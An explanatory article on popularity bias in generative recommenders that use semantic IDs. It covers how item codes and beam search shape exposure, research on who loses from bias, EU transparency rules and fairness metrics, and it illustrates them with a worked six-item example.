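# Popularity bias in generative recommenders: how training and item identifiers decide which items get shown

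## How a generative recommender chooses what to show

A recommender system chooses which few items from a catalogue of videos, products, songs or advertisements to show each user. Large systems learn to do this from records of what people chose before. A generative recommender is a recent kind that borrows its method from language models. Every item has a short code, and the model generates the code of the next item one piece at a time, as a language model generates text. Popularity bias means giving popular items more places in recommendation lists than some stated standard allows. Earlier recommenders also had this problem, but generative recommenders have new parts, especially the item codes and the piece-by-piece generation, and each of these parts can introduce popularity bias.

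### Logs and their long tail

A generative recommender is trained on an interaction log, a time-ordered record of what each user clicked, watched, bought or reviewed. Engineers turn each user's history into training examples in which the model predicts item t + 1 from the first t items.

Interactions are spread very unevenly across a catalogue. In *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted impressions (the times an item was shown to someone) in Meta's advertising data. The top 0.1% of items received 25% of all impressions, the next 5.5% received half, and the remaining 94.4% shared the last quarter. An average item in the top group had about 900 times as many impressions as an average item in the bottom group. Plotted in order of popularity, such counts form a narrow peak and a long, low tail. The most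 popular items, often the top 20%, are called head items, and the rest are called tail items.

### Scoring every item, or generating an identifier

A conventional sequential recommender uses the log to learn a score for every item. The standard example is SASRec, which Kang and McAuley (2018) introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* and built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each item has its own embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The transformer takes a user's past items in order and condenses them into a single history vector h. The score of item i is the inner product of h and the item's embedding, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The system ranks the catalogue by score and shows the top items. For training, Kang and McAuley paired each item a user chose with one random item the user had not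 chosen, and adjusted the model to raise the chosen item's score and lower the other's.

They also tested a much cruder method, which ranks items by popularity and gives every user the same order. On data from Steam, a video game shop, this method ranked the game a user chose next in the top ten of 101 candidates 72% of the time, compared with 87% for SASRec. The test overstates how well ranking by popularity works, because the other 100 candidates were drawn at random and most items in a long-tailed catalogue are obscure. Even so, popularity carries information about what people will choose next, and a model trained to predict choices will use it.

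*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different design called TIGER. It represents each item by a semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens built so that similar items share tokens. For example, an item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble one with (10, 21, 40) more than one with (10, 23, 32). The transformer takes the semantic IDs in a user's history and generates the semantic ID of the next item one token at a time, instead of computing a list of item scores.

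On a dataset of Amazon reviews of beauty products, TIGER had the right next item among its first five recommendations about 4.5% of the time, against 3.9% for SASRec. When Rajput and colleagues replaced TIGER's identifiers with random codes but still had the model generate them, the figure fell to about 3.0%, below SASRec. TIGER also differs from the original SASRec in its training loss and its use of item text, so if one model favours head items more than the other, this comparison alone cannot show that the identifiers are the cause.

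### One recommendation, step by step

We can follow a recommendation through the whole process using a catalogue of six items, each with a two-token semantic ID, and a log of 100 interactions.

| Item | Semantic ID | Training interactions |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 50 |
| B | (1, 2) | 6 |
| C | (1, 3) | 4 |
| D | (2, 1) | 20 |
| E | (2, 2) | 10 |
| F | (2, 3) | 10 |

Items A, B and C, which share first token 1, have 60 interactions in total, and the items with first token 2 have 40. A fifth of six items rounds to one, so A is the head item and the other five are the tail, although D is not obscure.

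The process starts with a description of the item. In TIGER, a ready-made neural network called a text encoder converts the item's title, price, brand and category into a vector of 768 numbers, and items with similar descriptions get similar vectors. Some systems also use pictures, sound or records of which items the same people choose. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) uses only titles and descriptions, partly because a new podcast episode needs an ID at once, before it has any listeners.

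Residual quantisation turns the vector into tokens. At each position t of the semantic ID there is a codebook, a list of tokens with one vector apiece. Write cₜ(k) for the vector of token k in codebook t, and let r₁ be the item's own vector. Two formulas then do all the work:

sₜ = the k that minimises ‖rₜ − cₜ(k)‖

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − cₜ(sₜ)

The first step picks the token whose vector is nearest to what remains of the item's vector. The second step subtracts the token's vector from that remainder and passes the difference, called the residual, to the next codebook. Each token therefore encodes what the earlier ones left unexplained.

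Suppose item B has the vector (3.4, 0.6). The first codebook holds (4, 0) for token 1 and (0, 4) for token 2. B is nearer to (4, 0), so its first token is 1, and subtracting (4, 0) leaves a residual of (−0.6, 0.6). The second codebook holds (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0, −1) for tokens 1, 2 and 3. The residual is nearest to (−0.5, 0.5), so B's second token is 2 and its semantic ID is (1, 2). The remainder, (−0.1, 0.1), is lost.

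The codebook vectors come from the items. Spotify's system groups the residuals at each position into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a codebook vector. TIGER trains a small neural network, RQ-VAE, to learn the codebooks together with a compressed form of the item vectors. Both systems use four tokens with 256 options each, so a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens allows about 4.3 billion combinations. In TIGER, the fourth token only distinguishes items that share the first three.

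*Semantic IDs for Recommender Systems at Snapchat* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets several items share one ID, then chooses among them by rules such as freshness or cumulative view time. Because cumulative view time is a measure of popularity, such a system could favour popular items at this last step even if it generated perfectly balanced tokens.

With IDs in place, a user's history becomes a string of tokens. Someone who chose D and then E enters the model as 2, 1, 2, 2. For the next position the transformer outputs a logit, or raw score, for every token in the codebook, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

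p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are all positive and sum to one, so one token can gain probability only if others lose it. In the six-item catalogue, logits of 1.0 and 0.6 for the two first tokens would give probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. The model then appends the first token to its input and does the same for the second. As Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, set out, the probability of an item is the product of its token probabilities:

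P(item | history) = p(s₁ | history) × p(s₂ | history, s₁) × …

A model that ignores the history and reproduces the frequencies in the log would give first token 1 a probability of 60/100 and, after it, second token 1 a probability of 50/60. The product is 0.50, which is A's share of the log. B's probability is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, which also matches its share. Splitting items into tokens therefore doesn't distort their probabilities as long as the token probabilities are right and the system considers every item, but neither condition is guaranteed in practice.

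The model learns these probabilities by training with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item the user chose. Under the frequency-copying model, a user who chose A produces a loss of −ln 0.50, or 0.69. A user who chose B produces a loss of −ln 0.06, or 2.81, which is the sum of 0.51 for the first token and 2.30 for the second. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over the whole log.

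A real catalogue can contain billions of items, so the recommender has to find probable ones without computing the product for every one. Beam search does this by keeping only a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences at each step. With a beam of two, both first tokens in the example survive the first step. Their six continuations have probabilities 0.50, 0.06, 0.04, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the search returns A and D, and a lookup table maps the two IDs back to items. Once the search drops a partial sequence, it can no longer return any item whose ID begins with that sequence.

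A model can also generate a combination of tokens that belongs to no item. Between 0.1% and 1.6% of the IDs in TIGER's top ten were invalid in this way, depending on the dataset. That is a very small share, given that there are 4.3 billion possible combinations and only 10,000 to 20,000 items in each catalogue. Many systems prevent invalid IDs by allowing, at each step, only tokens that continue an existing ID. Chen and colleagues do this in the controlled part of their study. Their evaluation code then removes items the user already had and fills any empty places with popular ones. Anyone auditing a recommender should check for such padding early, because it adds popular items that the model did not generate.

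### Where platforms use semantic IDs

Several large platforms use generative recommenders in production. At YouTube, He, Heldt and colleagues adapted a language model to generate the IDs of videos from a corpus of billions (*PLUM*, 2025). They found that beam search performed better than random decoding but gave somewhat less diverse results. Spotify's system suggests podcasts that a listener does not already follow regularly. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reports that Snapchat's move to a generator built on a large language model raised view time by 0.37% over its previous generative system. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, generates advertising candidates in real time.

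In all four of these cases, the generator proposes candidates, and later models can affect which ones the user sees. A skewed list may therefore be the result of a later stage. By contrast, the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model in Kuaishou's main video system that does both retrieval and ranking. It handled about 25% of queries in the main parts of the company's two apps.

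Semantic IDs are also used as input features in ranking models, which do not generate anything. A ranking model starts from a given item and estimates how likely the user is to click on it, and the tokens help describe the item. Li, Salah and colleagues (2026), in *IDs That Mean Something*, name Google, Kuaishou and Meta as companies that use semantic IDs this way. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) describes a test at YouTube that replaced randomly assigned codes with semantic IDs in a production ranking model. Meta uses them for ranking in its advertising system, and Snapchat uses them for both ranking and generation. In a ranking model, head and tail items can still influence each other through the tokens they share, but there is no softmax over tokens and no beam, so not all findings about popularity bias in generation apply.

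### Two meanings of exposure bias

In the study of popularity bias, an item's exposure is the number of times it appears in recommendation lists, summed over users. Researchers use the phrase "exposure bias" for two problems that have little in common.

One lies in the logs, which record choices only among the items that a system showed. YouTube's generative model, for instance, trains on videos that users clicked, and users cannot click a video they were never shown. Kang and McAuley note that an item missing from a user's history may be one the user disliked or one the user never came across. Suppose that an earlier system showed item A 500 times and item B 20 times, and that users chose A 50 times and B 6 times, as in the catalogue above. Users then chose A 10% of the times they saw it and B 30% of the times they saw it. A model trained on the counts of choices alone cannot account for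 this difference, and if its own recommendations later become training data, the gap can persist.

The other problem affects sequence models in general, including language models. During training, a model predicts each token of an ID from the correct tokens before it. If a user's next choice was D, with the ID (2, 1), the model is trained to predict the 1 after the correct 2, whatever probability it gave to that 2. In use, the model has to continue from the tokens it has generated itself. If it starts with a 1, it can't reach D on that path and must choose among A, B and C, although the user's history may never have led to any of them in the log. Longer IDs leave more room for this kind of mistake.

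These two problems have little in common, and they need different fixes. Recording what the system showed, or choosing a small share of recommendations at random, would help with gaps in the log but not with wrong prefixes. Wrong prefixes call for something like training the model to recover from its own mistaken tokens, which would not help with the gaps.

### Popularity bias and amplification

A model can favour popular items simply because its data contain more interactions with them. Amplification is the part of popularity bias that the system adds to the imbalance already in its data. Suppose the six-item system fills 100 places and gives 70 of them to A. Equal exposure would give each item about 17 places, so A gets 53 extra. But A had 50% of the interactions in the log, which corresponds to 50 places. So 33 of the extra places match the imbalance in the data, and the system added the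 other 20. If it had given A exactly 50 places, there would still be popularity bias by the equal-exposure standard, but no amplification.

Papers use different baselines to measure popularity bias. *CRAB* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares recommendations with past interactions. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of generated tokens with the choices in held-out test data. If tastes have shifted between the two periods, the same model can look more biased on one measure than on the other.

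Comparing two models trained on the same log avoids some of that trouble, since both learn from the same imbalance. *CRAB* also made this comparison and found that, relative to SASRec, TIGER recommended the top 20% of items 7.2% more often and MiniOneRec, a newer generative system, 6.7% more often. Both recommended the rest of the catalogue less often than SASRec did.

The opposite seems to have happened at YouTube, where He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of each model's impressions. The count for their generative model was 2.6 times that of the older production model for long videos, and 13 times for short ones. This is good evidence that generation need not narrow what a platform shows. It does not settle whether the most popular videos got more than their share, because a model can use a small part of its impressions to show many more videos and still give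 most of the rest to a few popular ones.

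## Who loses when popular items take most of the places

A recommendation list has a fixed number of places, so extra exposure for popular items means less for the rest. This may harm users who prefer less popular items, or the people who make and sell those items. The whole market may also suffer if better items no longer tend to be more successful. Researchers have looked for all three kinds of harm, but almost entirely in conventional recommenders, which score every item, or in experiments and models with no personalised recommender. Their results show how popularity bias can affect people, but not how much of that bias a generative recommender produces.

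### Film viewers with niche tastes

*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2019) used a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to about 3,900 films on MovieLens. It defined the most-rated 20% of films as popular and ranked users by the share of their rated films that were popular. Popular films made up over 85% of those rated by the top fifth of users, the blockbuster group, but less than half of those rated by the bottom fifth, the niche group. Niche users rated the most films on average, so they gave a recommender more information than other users did.

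Abdollahpouri and colleagues then trained four standard algorithms on 80% of the ratings and had each recommend ten films per user. All four gave every group a larger share of popular films than its members had chosen themselves, and the increase was largest for niche users.

To compare the groups, they also measured what later papers call popularity lift. A film's popularity is the share of users who have rated it, and the lift for a group is:

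lift = (average popularity of recommended films − average popularity of films in users' histories) / average popularity of films in users' histories

A lift of zero means that the recommendations are as popular as users' past choices. Niche users had the largest lift under every algorithm, but the formula makes that likely whenever people receive similar lists. Suppose everyone gets the same ten films, with an average popularity of 0.30. A user whose past films average 0.10 has a lift of 2.0, and a user whose past films average 0.25 has a lift of 0.2. The first user's list is a worse match to past choices, but lift does not measure whether that user would dislike the films. Accuracy is better evidence of that.

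### Music and anime

Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the study with 3,000 users of the music service Last.fm and 352,805 artists. They split the users into three equal groups by how much each person's listening overlapped with that of all Last.fm users in the data. This time, none of the personalised algorithms produced a clear difference in popularity lift between the groups.

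Accuracy did differ between the groups. The measure was the average error in predicting how much a user would listen to an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. With the most accurate algorithm, the error was 38.5 for the least mainstream listeners, 37.3 for the most mainstream and 30.6 for the middle group. Kowald and colleagues suggest that the middle group did best because its members had listened to more artists, 715 on average compared with about 500 in the other two groups. The amount of data about a user may therefore matter as much as how unusual their taste is.

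*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) brings together results for films, anime and music, with 1,000 users in each group. The table shows results for UserKNN, an algorithm that recommends what similar users liked. The errors are on rating scales of 1–5 for films, 1–10 for anime and 1–1,000 for music.

| Users' interest in popular items | Film error | Film lift | Anime error | Anime lift | Music error | Music lift |
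|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.74 | 54.32 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.34 | 0.22 | 46.76 | 0.82 |
| High | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1.31 | 0.08 | 49.75 | 0.80 |

Users with little interest in popular items had the largest errors in all three domains, and the mix of genres they were offered differed most from the mix in their histories. The differences in error are consistent but small, at 0.08 of a point on a five-point scale for films. Music is again the exception on popularity lift. Kowald attributes this to people playing the same artists repeatedly, while the formula counts each artist in a user's history only once.

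### How the choice of test changes the result

Naghiaei and colleagues ran a third version of the study, using book ratings, in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022). They found that most algorithms gave readers with niche or varied tastes less accurate lists, made up mainly of popular books. The film and book studies both found the largest popularity lift among niche users, but the 2019 music study did not.

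Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, ran 11 algorithms on data from all three domains to find out why. Much of the disagreement came from which items an algorithm was allowed to recommend during the test. In the music study, each algorithm could recommend only items that the user had rated in the held-out test data. If a user has eight such items and the list has ten places, the algorithm recommends all eight. Popular items appear in more people's test data, so they get recommended more often whatever the algorithm does.

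On the film data, this rule produced an average correlation of 0.85 between a film's popularity and how often the algorithms recommended it. The average fell to 0.28 when the algorithms could recommend any film the user had not rated in the training data. For one algorithm, NMF, it fell from 0.80 to −0.05. Daniil and colleagues recommend the second rule because it is closer to what a live system does.

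Under that rule, some algorithms served niche listeners on Last.fm much worse than the earlier studies had suggested. BPR, which learns to rank items a user chose above items they did not, recommended artists to niche listeners that were on average 581% more popular than the artists in their histories, compared with 214% for blockbuster listeners. Daniil and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when held-out items appear nearer the top of the list. BPR scored 0.24 for niche listeners and 0.48 for blockbuster listeners, and the neural model NeuMF scored 0.28 and 0.55.

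NMF and UserKNN instead recommended artists far less popular than those in users' histories. This avoided popularity bias, but they scored no more than 0.015 for any group, meaning they recommended almost nothing that people had listened to. Daniil and colleagues used the default settings for every algorithm, so better-tuned versions might behave differently.

Which group gets the most lift also depends on how niche users are defined. With an algorithm called HPF, lift was highest for niche listeners (120%, against 87% for blockbuster listeners) when users were grouped by the share of popular artists in their histories. It was lowest for niche listeners (66%, against 122%) when users were grouped by how much their listening overlapped with that of all Last.fm users, as in the 2019 music study. Accuracy was lowest for the niche group under both definitions.

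Lower accuracy for people with niche tastes is therefore the better-supported finding. An auditor who reports only popularity lift could reach either conclusion. All of these studies compared recommendation lists with users' past behaviour, and none surveyed users about whether they were less satisfied.

*Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre et al., 2021) groups Last.fm users by gender rather than by niche taste, and reports that most of the recommenders tested intensified popularity bias for women.

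### Artists and authors

Research on creators has often compared them by gender. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians generally opposed steering listeners towards particular styles, but all nine thought promoting music by women was important.

Ferraro and colleagues then tested ALS, a widely used algorithm that learns a vector for each listener and each artist, on Last.fm data. Women accounted for 25.3% of users' past listening and 25.4% of the artists in the top-ten lists, but they were ranked much lower than men. Counting the top place as zero, the first man appeared at position 0.6 on average and the first woman at position 6.8. Some of this gap would arise by chance because the data has about three men for every woman, but in randomly generated lists the first woman appeared earlier, at position 3.3. People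 interact most with the top of a list, so women can get a smaller share of attention than of places.

Popularity bias does not explain this result in any simple way. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended the most popular artists to everyone instead, women received 32% of the places, and a woman was usually at the very top. But those lists contained only 336 different artists, compared with 15,194 for ALS. A few very successful women can raise women's share while most female artists get no exposure. An auditor therefore has to measure gender balance and popularity bias separately.

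The results for books are also mixed. In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2018) found that women wrote 22.7% of the books in the Library of Congress catalogue whose author's gender was on record. On Goodreads, a social network for readers, women wrote 37.7% of such books, and their books received 48.2% of the interactions.

Ekstrand and Kluver then generated 50 recommendations for each of 1,000 Goodreads users. Books by women made up about 45% of an average user's history and between 36% and 49% of the recommendations, depending on the algorithm. The lowest shares came from algorithms that learned only from ratings rather than from every recorded interaction. The worst case was on another site, BookCrossing, where one algorithm gave books by women 29% of the places, although they made up 41% of users' histories. That algorithm filled 50,000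 places with 69 different books, so its recommendations were barely personalised. Ekstrand and Kluver could identify the author's gender for only about 35% of the Goodreads books, and they do not know whether these books are typical of the rest.

Neither study measured what creators earned or compared newcomers with established names. There is even less evidence on sellers. Abdollahpouri and colleagues argue that popularity bias lets a few large brands dominate a market and leaves less room for innovation, but they did not test this.

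### An experiment with 48 songs

The best-known evidence about markets comes from Music Lab, an experiment reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. In effect, the researchers ran the same market eight times by randomly dividing this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

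In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who could see download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who could not see the counts. A song's success also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

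Music Lab tested social influence rather than a recommender. Nobody received a personalised list, and every participant could see all 48 songs. The ordered column in the second experiment most resembles a recommender's ranking, but that experiment changed both the order and the layout, so it cannot isolate the effect of position.

A later analysis of the experiment, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it, and found that other people's choices affected only the first. If users of recommenders behave the same way, a good but obscure song suffers mainly because few people try it, and extra exposure could help it.

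In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### The case for recommending popular items

Popular items are often popular because many people like them, so recommending them can work much better than choosing at random, though far less well than the best systems. In the Last.fm data of Ferraro and colleagues, 9% of the recommendations in most-popular lists were artists from the user's held-out listening, compared with 0.1% for random lists and 30% for ALS.

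The six-item catalogue shows why a system with little information about its users will favour popular items. Suppose it must show one item to each of 100 users whose tastes match the log, so that 50 want A, 20 want D, 10 each want E and F, 6 want B and 4 want C. If the system can't tell the users apart, showing A to everyone satisfies 50 people. Showing items in proportion to their share of the log satisfies about 32, and showing all six equally often satisfies about 17. The policy with the most popularity bias satisfies the most people, but it fails all 50 who wanted something other than A. Only better information about individual users can help those 50 without making the people who want A worse off.

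This defence assumes that the log reflects what people like. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, summarises theoretical work by Cañamares and Castells showing that whether this assumption is safe depends on how users' chance of coming across an item is related to their chance of liking it. The assumption fails for items A and B in the earlier example, where A led only because the system had shown it more often. Daniil and colleagues add that users probably know very popular items already and gain little from having them recommended.

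Forcing other items into a list also hurts some users, who will get poor matches. In a simulation by Ferraro and colleagues, moving every male artist down 7 positions reduced NDCG by 4.9% on average, and moving them down 20 positions reduced it by 15%. Ekstrand and Kluver compared two kinds of adjustment. When the algorithms learned from every kind of Goodreads interaction, making lists half male and half female reduced accuracy by 1.7% to 7.1% with the better of their two methods. Matching the gender balance of each user's own history reduced it by at most 4.2%, and with one algorithm didn't reduce it at all. When the algorithms learned from ratings alone, half-and-half lists reduced accuracy by 6.5% with one algorithm and by 23% with another that was already very inaccurate. Adjustments that follow a user's own tastes thus seem to reduce accuracy less than a fixed quota does.

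These figures may overstate the loss, because the tests count a recommendation as wrong if the user had never come across the item. Lesota and colleagues also found that algorithms which amplified popularity bias less were not necessarily less accurate.

### When ranking by popularity raises quality

Two mathematical models examine whether popularity ranking helps good items rise. In Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, every item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1. A share β of choices follows popularity, and the rest follow quality. When a choice follows popularity, the chance of picking the item at rank r is proportional to:

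r^(−α)

If α is 0, rank makes no difference. If α is 1, the top item is twice as likely to be chosen as the second, and if α is 2, it is four times as likely.

Nematzadeh and colleagues simulated a million choices, 1,000 times for each setting. When every choice followed quality, the average quality of chosen items was about 0.67. Letting some choices follow popularity raised this average, which was highest when about 40% of choices did so and α was 1. The popularity-based choices sent more people to good items that the other choices had already identified. With α at 2, choices concentrated too early on whichever items had an early lead, which lowered average quality. Whenever some choices followed popularity, the ranking of items by popularity matched their ranking by quality less well, even when average quality rose.

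Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, used the same ranking formula but made a different assumption about users. In their model, each user looks at K items, drawn with a bias towards popular ones, and picks the best of them. They asked how large K has to be for popularity to end up in the same order as quality:

- With no popularity bias, looking at two items is enough, although the average quality of what people choose is low.
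- With α above 0 and up to 1, users may have to look at a disproportionately large number of items.
- With α above 1, a small K is enough again, but as α grows the best item takes over the market.

Some users may take the most popular item without comparing it with others. If enough users do this, the items never end up in the right order, however carefully everyone else chooses.

Mild popularity bias gives the best average quality in the model of Nematzadeh and colleagues but causes the most trouble in the model of Gaeta and colleagues. These results seem to conflict partly because the models measure different outcomes. They also differ in where information about quality comes from. At the best setting in the Nematzadeh model, 60% of choices ignore popularity and can fall on any item in the catalogue, so an obscure item always has a chance to be chosen for its quality. In the Gaeta model,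 people can judge only the items that reach them, which is closer to the position of someone using a recommender. This suggests that popularity is a safer guide on a platform where many choices come from search, friends or browsing than on one where nearly all come from the recommender.

Both models leave out personalisation and, in their basic form, assume that everyone agrees on which items are best. The best item for most people may be a poor choice for a user with niche tastes, so even a market that ranks quality perfectly could serve that user badly.

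### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws deal directly with how platforms rank and recommend. Both require openness, and neither limits popularity bias as such.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change them. A platform that uses view count as a main ranking criterion would have to disclose this but could continue to do it. The duty is harder to apply when a model has learned to favor popular items from its training data and no engineer chose popularity as a criterion.

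Article 38 of the act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep such a feed once they had chosen it. A feed without profiling could show posts in chronological order, or it could show everyone the same most popular items. The second option would satisfy the requirement but could make popularity bias much worse, as the 336 artists in the Last.fm experiment illustrate.

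Articles 34 and 35 require the same large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the design of their recommenders. These include harm to media pluralism and to the right to non-discrimination. Popularity bias could count as one of these risks if, for example, it pushed small news outlets out of view. The act does not specify how to measure exposure or how much inequality is too much.

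Sellers have some protection under the platform-to-business regulation (Regulation 2019/1150). Article 5 requires services such as online marketplaces and app stores to tell the businesses that use them which main parameters determine ranking, why those parameters matter more than others, and whether payment can affect the result. A new seller can find out that past sales count heavily, but gains no right to a better position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law.

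## Setting a standard for exposure and measuring the gap

European law doesn't specify how much exposure an item should get, so anyone auditing a recommender has to choose a standard before measuring. Researchers use four main standards: equal exposure for every item, exposure in proportion to past interactions, exposure in proportion to relevance, and recommendations that match each user's taste for popular items. Recommendations that meet one standard exactly can fall far short of another.

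### Four standards

Equal exposure is the easiest standard to check. It doesn't account for what people want, so it makes most sense for items nobody has had a chance to judge yet, such as new uploads.

*Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) instead compares exposure with past interactions. This standard is useful for detecting whether a recommender amplifies the imbalance in those interactions, but it treats the existing imbalance as the baseline, including any part that arose because an earlier system showed some items more than others.

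Relevance offers a way to question the log. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's relevance as the share of users who would find it relevant. They also weight each place by its position, since people look most at the top of a list, and give position j an exposure of 1/log(1 + j). In their example, a hiring site ranks six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, which gives them about 64% of the exposure, although the average difference in relevance is only 0.03. Under the relevance standard, two groups should satisfy:

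exposure of group 1 / relevance of group 1 = exposure of group 2 / relevance of group 2

That would give the men 51% and the women 49%. A single ranking usually can't achieve this split, because someone has to come first. Singh and Joachims therefore choose at random among several rankings, with probabilities set so that the average exposure matches the split. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of the field, describes a related approach that adds up each item's attention and relevance over a long series of rankings.

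Items A and B from the earlier example show how far relevance and past interactions can diverge. Users chose A 10% of the times they saw it and B 30%. A system that gives A 50 places and B 6 matches the log exactly. But A gets 50/0.10 = 500 places per unit of relevance and B gets 6/0.30 = 20, so relative to relevance, A gets 25 times as much exposure as B. The true gap may be smaller, because the earlier system may have shown B only to people likely to want it.

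Relevance is hard to measure. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) defines a group's relevance as the average of its items' inferred relevance, which in practice often means a model's estimate. If that model has learned to favour popular items, exposure and estimated relevance will share that bias, and the system will pass a test that compares the two.

All three standards add up exposure over all users, so they can miss mismatches that affect every individual. Suppose each of the 100 interactions in the log came from a different user, and 50 users chose A, the most popular item, while the other 50 chose one of the other five items. If the system recommends the other five items to the users who chose A, in the same proportions as in the log, and recommends A to everyone else, total exposure matches the log exactly, even though every user gets an item that is more or less popular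 than the one they chose.

Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, developed a measure that detects this. Imagine a user who has chosen B, C, D, E and F once each and receives A, D, E and F as recommendations. Half of the recommended items have 10 or fewer training interactions. If the recommendations matched the user's taste, about half of the user's past items would also have 10 or fewer, but 80% do. The recommendations are too popular for this user. Schirmer and colleagues make the comparison at m points along the popularity scale and average the squared differences, which gives the popularity calibration error (PCE):

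PCE = (1/m) Σⱼ (τⱼ − τ̂ⱼ)²

Here τⱼ is a fraction of the recommended items, counted up from the least popular, and τ̂ⱼ is the fraction of the user's past items that fall below the same popularity level. In the example, the midpoint contributes (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09. A perfect match scores zero. Squaring removes the sign that would show whether the recommendations are too popular or too obscure, so Schirmer and colleagues also plot τ̂ⱼ against τⱼ.

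They applied this to SASRec, a conventional sequential recommender, using lists of 100 items from four datasets. The lists suited users well in a dataset of visits to places in Tokyo, but were on average slightly too niche in two film datasets and one of beer reviews. Steering every user away from popular items therefore tended to make the match worse. When the steering was set to reduce accuracy by no more than a tenth, it more than doubled the error for the Tokyo visits and the smaller film dataset, though it reduced the error by 10% for the larger film dataset. Steering each user towards or away from popular items as needed reduced the error by 4% to 16% across the four datasets and hardly changed the overall popularity of recommendations.

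A 2019 study also used the smaller film dataset, MovieLens 1M, and found that four conventional algorithms recommended too many popular films to every group of users. That study tested different algorithms and used lists of ten films rather than 100. A longer list has to draw on less popular films, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Singh and Joachims doubt that one definition of fairness can suit every ranking system. Past interactions are the most practical standard for finding which part of a generative recommender adds popularity bias, because every system logs them and comparing recommendations with them isolates what the system added. To judge whether the recommendations suit users, an auditor has to compare each user's recommendations with that user's history.

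### Measuring the gap in six items

In the first section, the six-item system gave A 70 of 100 places. Suppose it gave 20 of the remaining 30 to D, 6 to E and 4 to F.

| Item | Share of log | Share of places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

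Jiang and colleagues call this difference group unfairness (GU) when they calculate it for a group of items. They summarise it over all groups in two ways, as mean group unfairness (MGU) and disparity group unfairness (DGU):

GU = group's share of places − group's share of past interactions

MGU = average of |GU| over all groups

DGU = largest GU − smallest GU

Let items A and D form the head and the other four items form the tail. The head's share rises from 0.70 in the log to 0.90 in the recommendations, so its GU is +0.20 and the tail's is −0.20. MGU is 0.20 and DGU is 0.40. With only two groups, whatever one gains the other loses, so DGU is always twice MGU. MGU ignores direction, so a system that instead raised the tail's share by 0.20 would get the same score.

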